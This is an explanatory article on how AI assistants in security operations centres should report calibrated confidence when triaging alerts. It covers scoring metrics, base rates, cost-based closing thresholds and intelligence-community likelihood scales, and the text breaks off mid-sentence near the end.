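# Calibrated uncertainty reporting by AI assistants in security incident triage

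## How alert triage works and what calibrated confidence means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and investigates possible attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American research non-profit MITRE, defines it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The team works mainly from alerts, which are records that detection tools raise when activity may be an attack. Triage is the initial decision to close an alert or escalate it for deeper investigation.

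Security teams now give part of alert triage to AI assistants, most of which run on large language models. The assistant reads an alert, gives a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review) and often gives a confidence level, such as 95%. These confidence levels are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right. For example, about 95 of every 100 verdicts given with 95% confidence should be correct.

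### From detection rule to decision

An alert begins as log entries. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the usual process, in which firewalls, servers, antivirus programs and network sensors send their records to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which converts them to a common format and checks them against rules. Analysts write these rules by deciding which events or combinations of events should raise an alert, and they revise rules that fire too often.

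*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company CrowdStrike, shows one alert with its main fields. The sensor on a Windows machine had classified it as "process injection", which means running code inside another program's process so that the activity appears to belong to that program. Attackers do this to hide, so an analyst who saw only the alert's title would worry.

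The rest of the record looks routine. The command line is `POWERPNT.EXE -Embedding`, which means PowerPoint started at another program's request, as happens when someone opens a slide inside a different document. The parent process is the Windows service that normally handles such requests. The file is common on that customer's machines and on other customers' machines. Two other fields record the detection mechanism's overall accuracy and the percentage of its alerts that proved to be threats, and both are zero. The assistant's verdict was benign. A calibrator, a separate model that estimates the probability that a verdict is right, put that probability at 0.99, high enough to close the alert automatically without human review.

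Without an assistant, the alert would have gone to a tier-1 analyst. Tier 1 is usually the most junior group in the SOC, and it decides only whether to close or escalate an alert. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey by Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, describes the common division of labour above tier 1: tier 2 investigates and repairs the damage, tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers that rules have missed, and a fourth tier manages the whole operation. The authority to act on a finding may lie outside the SOC. An analyst at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications on their networks.

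What does a tier-1 analyst look at? Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC to write down the steps for network alerts, and arrived at 13 pieces of information in four stages:

- Relevance: how specific the rule is, how old it is, and whether the machine falls within the agreed scope of monitoring.
- Other alerts: how often this one has fired before and why, and what else fired around the same time.
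- Context: the related logs, the traffic itself, what kind of machine the target is, and whether its behaviour changed afterwards.
- Evidence of attack: which attack this would be, who is behind the traffic, whether it succeeded, and whether the customer cares about this sort of event.

Much of this is a chain of lookups in systems that are not connected to each other. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain at a university SOC where two of the researchers worked as analysts, in which each query needs the result of the one before. The analyst checks an outside address against reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, uses the network's address records to identify the device, and then finds the owner in a device registry.

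Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it. An escalated alert gets a second look from someone more experienced, but a closed alert may get none, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out. An attack whose alert is closed can therefore continue. This is why so much of the literature on assistants concerns the benign verdict.

### False detections and benign triggers

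An alert that turns out not to be an attack is usually called a "false positive". The term covers two different situations. One is a false detection, where the rule fires although the thing it was meant to find did not happen. Expel, a company that runs security monitoring for others, gives the example of a tool that flagged a login as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky. Kersten and colleagues describe "lucky hits", where a random sequence of bytes matches a loosely written rule.

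In a benign trigger, the rule finds what it was written to find, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. One analyst gave Alahmadi and colleagues the example of a rule that correctly detects vulnerable versions of Java. Many companies run old versions of Java, so the rule produces a flood of alerts that nobody will act on.

The line between a benign trigger and a false detection is not always clear. Another customer in the same interviews sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack on databases in which "drop table" is a command. Expel's test for a false positive is whether the rule's logic has diverged from its intent. By that test these alerts were false detections, because no database command was involved, though they resemble benign triggers in that the rule matched its text exactly.

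Microsoft Sentinel lets analysts close an incident as "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" or as "False Positive, incorrect alert logic". An answer on a Microsoft help forum gives a penetration test, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it, as an example of a benign positive. The CrowdStrike data have one label for everything that is not malicious. That label and the other printed fields do not show whether the PowerPoint alert fired when no injection took place or when the sensor saw a real but routine Windows operation between processes.

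The difference between false detections and benign triggers matters to an assistant because they need different remedies. Engineers can repair a rule that makes false detections, but recognizing a benign trigger takes local knowledge that may not exist in any system the assistant can query. At the university SOC, a rule fired on connections to Cloudflare tunnels, which make a machine inside a network reachable from outside. Such connections look suspicious, but the analysts knew that students there routinely run their own devices and set up tunnels. An assistant without that knowledge is right to report doubt, even though the analysts can justifiably be nearly certain.

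### Where an assistant enters

In its most limited role, the assistant scores alerts and people work down the ranked list. The ranking only has to be good enough that attacks tend to appear near the top. But if nobody finishes the list, the alerts at the bottom have in effect been closed. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) also describes filters that in effect close alerts by removing them before the queue forms.

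In the advisory role, the assistant investigates and a person decides. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that can run queries but cannot change anything. It drafts a report with an assessment and a recommendation, which the analyst edits and signs. The assistant's stated confidence then affects the decision only through the analyst who reads it, so alert fatigue and automation bias become important. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care that follows long exposure to mostly false alerts. Ndichu and colleagues propose to measure it by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the rate of false positives, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

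When alerts are closed automatically, a threshold on the confidence number decides which ones to close, and no analyst reviews that decision. An error in the number can therefore lead the SOC to miss a real attack or investigate a false alarm.

Finally, an assistant can act on systems. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 people do everything, and at level 1 software scores alerts and recommends steps. At level 2 the software prepares an action, such as cutting a critical server off from the network, and waits for approval. At level 3 it deletes phishing emails and isolates machines by itself, and calls for a human when it flags uncertainty or a new attack pattern. At level 4 people only audit and set policy.

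They also give a formula for how much autonomy to allow:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the trust in the system, and the λs are weights, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust rises with past performance and explainability and falls with uncertainty. The general idea is sensible, but the formula gives the system complete autonomy whenever trust is complete (T = 1), however risky the task, so it is better read as a sketch than as a rule for deployment.

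### Scoring a hundred verdicts

Suppose an assistant has judged 100 alerts, and the SOC has since determined which were real attacks. The numbers are invented, and attacks are far more common in this example than in an actual alert queue.

| Verdict | Stated confidence | Alerts | Verdict right | Share right | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 3 |
| Benign | 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 6 |
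| Malicious | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| Malicious | 60% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8 |
| All | | 100 | 88 | 88% | 26 |

Precision is the share of verdicts of one kind that are right. The assistant called 20 alerts malicious and 17 of them were, so its precision for malicious verdicts is 85%. Recall is the share of true cases of that kind that the assistant found. It found 17 of the 26 attacks, so its recall is 65%. It missed the other nine, which gives a false-negative rate of 9/26, or about 35%. For benign verdicts, precision is 71/80 (89%) and recall is 71/74 (96%).

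These figures depend on the confidence threshold. If the SOC automatically closes only benign verdicts given with 95% confidence, it closes 60 alerts, of which three are attacks. Benign precision rises to 95%, and benign recall drops to 57/74, or 77%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Of this assistant's four points, those at 95% and 90% confidence lie on the line. The point at 80% lies below it because only 70% of those verdicts were correct, which means the assistant was overconfident. The point at 60% lies above it because 80% were correct, which means the assistant was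 underconfident. However, that last point rests on ten verdicts, and an assistant whose true accuracy was 60% would get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six. A reliability diagram is therefore hard to trust unless it shows how many verdicts each point is based on.

Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one number. For each group, take the gap between stated confidence and share right, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of the alerts:

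ECE = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.04

So the stated confidence is off by four percentage points on average. This figure depends on how the verdicts are grouped. If all 100 are put into a single group, the average stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts are both 88%. The ECE is then zero, because the overconfidence at 80% cancels the underconfidence at 60%.

The Brier score doesn't require grouping the verdicts. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right verdict at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.95², or about 0.90. The four rows of the table add 2.85, 4.40, 0.90 and 2.00, which makes 10.15 over 100 verdicts and a Brier score of 0.1015.

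Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the assistant's scores rank attacks above benign activity. Each score is the probability of an attack, so a verdict of "benign, 95%" becomes 5%. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign alert, counting ties as half. The AUC for this table is 89%, and guessing would give 50%. Halving all the probabilities would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, so a tool can rank alerts well and still give unreliable confidence numbers.

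The Brier score mixes the two properties, and one can pull them apart:

0.1015 = 0.0060 − 0.0969 + 0.1924

The first term is the calibration error, this time with squared gaps. The second is the credit for separating the alerts into groups with different attack rates (5%, 30%, 80% and 90%, against 26% overall). The third is 0.26 × 0.74, the score of an assistant that gives every alert a 26% chance of being an attack.

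Suppose an assistant answers "benign, 99.9%" to every alert in a queue where one alert in a thousand is an attack. Over a thousand alerts, it is right 999 times. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and its single point on the diagonal. Its Brier score is about 0.001, a hundred times better than the score of the assistant in the table. But it misses every attack, so its malicious recall is zero. Its AUC is 50% because it gives every alert the same score. Tsegai and colleagues make the same point about workload, noting that a system that dismisses every alert leaves analysts with nothing to do.

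The "99.9%" assistant has a low Brier score because attacks are so rare in its queue that always answering "benign" adds almost no error. On the 100 alerts in the table, an assistant that always answered "benign, 74%" would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.1924, clearly worse than 0.1015. Brier scores from queues with different base rates are therefore not comparable. A SOC that automatically closed every benign verdict above 99% would close the "99.9%" assistant's entire queue, including the few real attacks, even though the stated confidence was accurate.

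## What probability and costs require of a triage verdict

Whether a SOC should close an alert depends on the assistant's verdict, how rare attacks are in the queue, and how much a missed attack costs compared with a review.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a queue holds 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks. The assistant has 99% recall and calls 1% of the benign alerts malicious. On average, it flags 9.9 of the attacks and 99.9 of the 9,990 benign alerts, so only about 9% of its roughly 110 malicious verdicts are right.

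Bayes' rule gives this share directly. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | malicious verdict) = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When 0.1% of alerts are attacks (b = 0.001) and the assistant flags 99% of attacks (r = 0.99) and 1% of benign alerts (f = 0.01), the probability that a flagged alert is an attack is 0.09. Benign verdicts are wrong far less often, about once in 100,000, but 99.9% of the alerts were benign to begin with.

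In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to security. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging such odds by intuition. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

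Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he drew on research from power stations and paper mills. He guessed that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 14.4 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. They tied 1,114 of them, or about 0.008%, to successful attacks. At that base rate, an assistant with the same 99% recall and 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 0.8% of its malicious verdicts. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks. If the SOC counts those as attacks too, and the error rates stay the same, the assistant would be right in 97% of its malicious verdicts.

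Recall also depends on whether alerts or attacks are counted. One compromised database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the rest. So the centre had three successful attacks with matching alerts in that period, and an assistant that found only the database server attack could have had very high recall per alert.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) gives a more extreme case of the same problem. The same alarms from a detector called MAGIC had a precision of 0.944 under one set of attack labels and below 0.001 under another. Much of the difference came from how many events each set labelled as attacks.

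### Moving an assistant to another queue

The table shows results for the assistant with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate at four organisations, or at the same organisation in four different months.

| Attacks per 10,000 alerts | Malicious verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 198 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 92% |

The assistant's AUC would be the same in every row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, which seems right for triage too. A vendor's single precision figure is of little use to a buyer whose queue has a different base rate.

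Stated probabilities need correcting after a move as well. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to do it. In terms of odds (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack), the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

An assistant calibrated for a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks might label an alert "benign, 98%", meaning a 2% probability of an attack. In a queue where 5% of alerts are attacks, the same alert should get a 9.6% probability of an attack, and the verdict should read "benign, 90%".

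Elkan's theorem assumes that only the proportion of attacks to benign alerts has changed, and that each kind still looks the way it did before. This is often doubtful in a SOC, because a new attack technique or new office software changes what the alerts look like. The team then needs freshly labelled alerts to recalibrate.

### A threshold for closing alerts

Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, M the cost of missing the attack and R the cost of a review. Closing the alert costs pM on average. Reviewing it costs R, provided that reviewers always recognise an attack. Closing is cheaper when

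pM < R, or p < R/M

A SOC that closes alerts below a 2% probability of attack is therefore acting as if missing an attack is as bad as doing fifty reviews. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes roughly an hour, so a miss would equal fifty hours of work, a little more than one analyst's working week. That looks low for a successful intrusion, given that the investigation after an attack at the supercomputing centre lasted 53 days on average.

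However, M is the cost of closing this one alert, which may be much less than the cost of the whole attack. Closing one of the 1,101 alerts from the database server would have done little harm if an analyst had opened the next one. Another attack at the centre, in which someone mined cryptocurrency from an internal account, set off only one alert. A SOC that uses the same M for both will review too many of the repeated alerts and too few of the isolated ones.

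R should be the same whether or not the alert turns out to be an attack, because the analyst spends the hour either way. This is easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known credit dataset whose cost table charges a bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Someone who enters zero for a correct escalation gets a threshold of R/(R + M) instead of R/M. If M is ten times R, the threshold is 9.1% instead of 10%, and at lower thresholds the difference hardly matters.

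Attacks that reviewers overlook have a larger effect on the threshold. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the attacks they see, each review is less useful and the threshold rises from R/M to R/(0.8M), or from 2% to 2.5%. Awkwardly, this means a SOC with tired analysts should close more alerts without review, unless it can reduce their fatigue.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined costs with base rates in a decision tree. They assumed that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm and used error rates similar to those of a detector in a 1998 American military evaluation. Under these assumptions, following the detector's alarms is the cheapest policy only if the share of sessions that are intrusions is between about one in 15 million and 0.71%. Below that range it is cheapest to ignore every alarm, and above it to treat every session as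 an intrusion. The 1998 evaluation had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, which is well inside the range.

### Average precision and the marginal closure

The closing rule applies to each alert separately, but SOCs usually judge automatic closure by average precision across all closed alerts. In an invented example, a SOC has closed 1,000 alerts and considers one miss as bad as fifty reviews.

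| Probability of attack | Alerts | Attacks | Cost of closing (in reviews) | Cost of reviewing (in reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 4% | 150 | 6 | 300 | 150 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The SOC was right about 98% of these closures, the precision at which analysts told Khanna and colleagues they would accept automatic closure. Yet closing all 1,000 alerts costs as much as reviewing them all. It is better to close the first 800 and review the other 200, which costs 400. The SOC would arrive at that policy by applying a 2% threshold to each alert's probability, but not by setting a 98% target for the average.

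The average precision can also improve without making the SOC any safer. If a noisy new rule turns the 800 easy alerts into 8,000, each with the same 0.5% probability of being an attack, average precision rises to 99.3%, but the SOC is still closing the fifty alerts that each have a one-in-five chance of being attacks.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It arises in tests for discrimination, which compare, for example, how often police searches of different groups of drivers find contraband. Police can apply the same threshold of suspicion to two groups and still find contraband at different rates, because risk is distributed differently within each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing averages can mislead in practice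 as well as in theory. A SOC can address this by checking the alerts just below the closing threshold separately from the easy ones.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

This works only if events that the assistant gives a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. An assistant trained or selected by score will tend to do whatever the score rewards, and some scores reward false certainty.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% probability of attack, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise). Reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while reporting 0% gives 0.10, so the assistant gets a better score by understating its uncertainty.

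The Brier score squares the distance, and this reverses the incentive. If the true probability is q and the assistant states s, the expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the assistant states, and the squared gap is zero only when s = q. In the example, an honest 10% scores 0.09, a stated 0% scores 0.10, and a stated 50% scores 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score.

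Log loss is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes false near-certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an alert is an attack, stated probabilities of 1% and 0.01% receive almost the same Brier penalty (0.980 and 0.9998), but their log loss penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. This difference matters in triage because the thresholds for closing an alert are close to zero.

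Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the Brier score equals the average loss from a forecaster's mistakes over every possible decision threshold from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Half of that range, the thresholds above 50%, applies only to people who would rather miss an attack than raise a false alarm. If a SOC's plausible thresholds run from 0.5% to 5%, they make up less than a twentieth of the range. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average over only a chosen interval, which suit triage better.

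Researchers seldom use any of these scores. In a model-assisted review of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

A proper scoring rule can reward honesty only about the labels in the record. If a SOC labels every closed alert benign without checking, an assistant scores best by predicting how alerts will be labeled.

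### When more evidence is worth its cost

"Needs review" can mean that an analyst should take over, or that someone should look something up first. Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, testing and treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold for treatment with two thresholds, between which the doctor should test.

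Suppose a miss costs fifty reviews and the assistant can ask an employee whether a strange login was hers, at a tenth of the cost of a review. Suppose also that 90% of attacks lead to a suspicious answer, as do 10% of benign logins. If the SOC escalates after a suspicious answer and closes the alert otherwise, the expected cost in reviews is

0.1 + 0.9p + 0.1 × 50p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2 + 5.8p

If p is the probability of attack, closing at once has an expected loss of 50p reviews, and escalating at once has a loss of one review. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.45% and 13.8%. At 2%, where closing and escalating have the same expected loss, asking reduces it from one review to 0.32.

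If the probability is 0.1%, the question is not worth asking, because even a suspicious answer would raise the probability only to 0.9%, and the SOC would still close the alert. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* states the general principle that a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision.

So a three-way answer needs more than a probability. Two alerts can have the same 2% probability, one because the assistant has read everything and the evidence is mixed, the other because it has not yet opened the log that would settle the question. The assistant would also have to report which lookup could change its verdict and by roughly how much. Tsegai and colleagues partly address this with a judge model that can conclude or continue the investigation. But the judge's instructions set fixed confidence levels, such as 0.8 for verdicts with direct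 support, and do not quantify the burden of a lookup or the harm of a missed attack.

### Too few hours for the queue

The closing rule assumes that the SOC can review every alert above the threshold. At the supercomputing centre, about 13,764 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking, and the SOC had nine members. If all nine spent eight hours a day on hour-long reviews, they would review 72 alerts, or about 0.5% of those remaining. The average number of alerts a day, including those blocked automatically, fell from 134,000 before December 2020 to 24,000 afterwards.

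With a fixed number of hours, the SOC should start with the alerts that have the largest expected loss, pM, and work down until time runs out. If every miss causes the same loss, only the order of the probabilities matters, so an assistant with good discrimination is sufficient even if its calibration is poor. Flores and colleagues accordingly recommend ranking measures such as AUC for decisions under a quota, and proper scoring rules when each decision is independent of the others.

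Calibration matters again when some missed attacks do more harm than others. Suppose an alert on a server that controls everyone's logins has a 1% probability of being an attack, and a miss would mean a loss equal to 500 reviews. The expected loss is five reviews. A laptop alert with a 4% probability and a loss of 50 reviews has an expected loss of two. If the assistant understates the server probability as 0.3%, the laptop wrongly goes first. Calibrated probabilities also let the SOC estimate how many attacks are in the alerts it doesn't read. For example, 10,000 unread alerts with an average probability of 0.01% contain about one attack.

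A model's ranking can do worse than a crude one, so it is worth testing the two against each other. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million alerts, grouped by machine, type and five-minute window, with enough review time for a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking placed 6.0% of the groups with attack labels in the quarter to be reviewed. Ranking by the number of alerts alone placed 42.4% there, and a random order would have placed about 25%. The model was given only alert signatures and rough counts, so an assistant that can read the underlying logs might do much better.

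Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, also consider who should review each alert. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each alert, then divides the alerts between the analysts and a classifier to minimize total cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests on financial fraud alerts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though the nine analysts were simulated.

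### A simulation of cost-aware confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (January 2026) tested the cost-based threshold on security data in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They used UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic from an Australian laboratory, and treated each network flow as an alert. They trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. They calibrated the logistic regression with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, and the random forest with isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls.

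They set the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.09%. They then compared three "interfaces", which in the simulation are simply three rules for escalating:

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
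| Logistic regression | Calibrated, at least 9.09% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, at least 9.09% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who act only on high confidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir's conclusion that such a mismatch substantially increases missed attacks holds only for the logistic regression. With the random forest, misses barely rose and the total cost fell slightly.

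The cost-based rule reduced costs about sixfold and fifteenfold compared with the 50% rule, and Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it was also best at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But it changed the threshold and the calibration together, so the table doesn't show how much calibration contributed. Applying the 9.09% threshold to the raw scores would have separated the two effects. The rule also includes a safety override that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. But it defines "uncertain" as a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, far above 9.09%, so the override never changes a decision.

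A comparison with escalating every alert is also missing. According to *Feasibility of Supervised Machine Learning for Cloud Security* (2018), the benchmark's test file has 37,000 normal records and 45,332 attacks. Escalating everything would therefore cost 37,000, which is less than the cost of logistic regression with the cost-based rule but more than the random forest's 18,777. More than half the test records are attacks, a far higher share than in a SOC's queue, so these results don't show how much a SOC would save.

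No analyst took part, so how people would respond to the calibrated display is still unknown. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study in which 25 people from a university and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts under all three interfaces, but leave it to future work.

### If nobody knows what a miss costs

All these calculations need a value for M, and it is reasonable to doubt that anyone has one. Ulvila and Gaffney noted that companies are reluctant to share their costs and that industry surveys are a poor substitute for an organisation's own analysis. The damage they list also ranges from the work of restoring a computer to the shutdown of a power grid, and the rare disasters may dominate the average.

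The usual reply is that any threshold implies a cost, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) make this point about cancer in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. (The closing rule would give five, because it includes the cost of the avoided biopsy in the cost of the miss.) By the closing rule, a SOC that closes alerts below 10% treats a miss as ten times as bad as a review, and one that closes them below 0.5% treats it as 200 times as bad.

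Vickers and colleagues also show that a rough range for the threshold can be enough. They plot the benefit of a prediction model at many thresholds, alongside the benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. In data on 740 men, using the model beat giving everyone a biopsy once the threshold reached about 10%, and it beat giving no one a biopsy up to about 90%. They thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the exact figure did not matter. The exact figure also does not matter for the 1,000 closed alerts above, because closing the 800 and reviewing the 200 is the best policy whether a miss is 30 or 190 times as bad as a review.

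I think the reply shows that a SOC cannot avoid the question, but not that the implied cost is correct. If the SOC chose its threshold to fit the hours available, the implied cost mostly reflects staffing and may not reflect anyone's judgement. And if the assistant is overconfident, and 6% of the alerts it puts at 2% are attacks, accepting that risk makes sense only if a miss costs less than about 17 reviews. Still, a manager who cannot put a price on an intrusion can probably say whether catching one more is worth fifty hours of analysts' time.

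## Standards for wording likelihood and confidence, and experiments on how readers take them

A closing threshold of 2% works only if the reader of a triage note can tell whether the assistant means 1% or 5%. "Unlikely to be malicious" could mean 1%, 5% or 30%. Intelligence agencies faced the same problem long before SOCs did and have written detailed rules for wording uncertainty.

### Official probability scales

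The American rules grew partly out of the flawed October 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to a history from the National Intelligence University, used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require in 2004 that reviewers check how intelligence products express uncertainty.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its rules for stating likelihood in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of seven terms, or a listed synonym, and each term has a range of probabilities. The ranges below come from the 2015 text, but the agencies' public page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest revision to June 2023.

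The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). It also has seven terms, but their ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers 22% or exactly 50%.

Security teams also exchange judgements by machine, often in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines an optional confidence field, a whole number from 0 to 100 for how confident the sender is that the data are correct. An appendix converts this number to five other scales, including one labelled "DNI Scale (ICD203)".

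| ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range | UK term | UK range (approximate) | STIX range for the ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | 0–9 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 10–19 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–39 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 40–59 |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% | 60–79 |
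| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% | 80–89 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | 90–100 |

The STIX ranges do not match those in ICD 203, the directive they refer to. A 57% judgement is "likely" under ICD 203, but software that follows the STIX table must display it as "roughly even chance". A 92% judgement is "very likely" under ICD 203 and "almost certain" under STIX. A ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* has a different, five-term scale, on which "likely" runs from 60% to 90%. An assistant that writes "likely" therefore has to say which scale it is using.

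None of these scales is fine enough for deciding which alerts to close automatically, because nearly all plausible closing thresholds fall in the lowest band. In the earlier example of 1,000 closed alerts, the 800 with a 0.5% probability of attack and the 150 with a 4% probability are all a "remote chance" on the UK scale. If the assistant reported only that phrase, the SOC would have to treat all 950 alike, which would require at least 500 reviews instead of 350.

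### Why likelihood and analytic confidence need separate statements

Likelihood is how probable a judgement is, and analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind it is. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. It forbids analysts from stating both a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They must also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

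In the first of two invented alerts, a script copied four gigabytes from an accounting server to a cloud storage account at night. The script ran under the login of a contractor who was allowed to make backups with that storage provider, but the destination account is not on the approved list. The assistant has read every relevant log, and the contractor has left and cannot be reached, so there is nothing left to check. The evidence is evenly balanced, so the assistant reports a 50% probability of attack.

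The second alert comes from the same rule on another server, where the sensor was offline and the logs are missing. The assistant's only evidence is that half of the rule's past alerts were attacks, so it again reports 50%, and both reports can be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose disconnecting a healthy server costs as much as 20 reviews, leaving an attacked server connected costs 50, and disconnecting it in time stops the attack. At 50%, disconnecting has an expected loss of 10 reviews and waiting has one of 25. If the SOC had to act immediately, it should disconnect both servers. But suppose someone can recover the second server's logs, and they would move the probability to either 5% or 95%. The SOC could then leave the server running in the first case and disconnect it in the second, with an expected loss of

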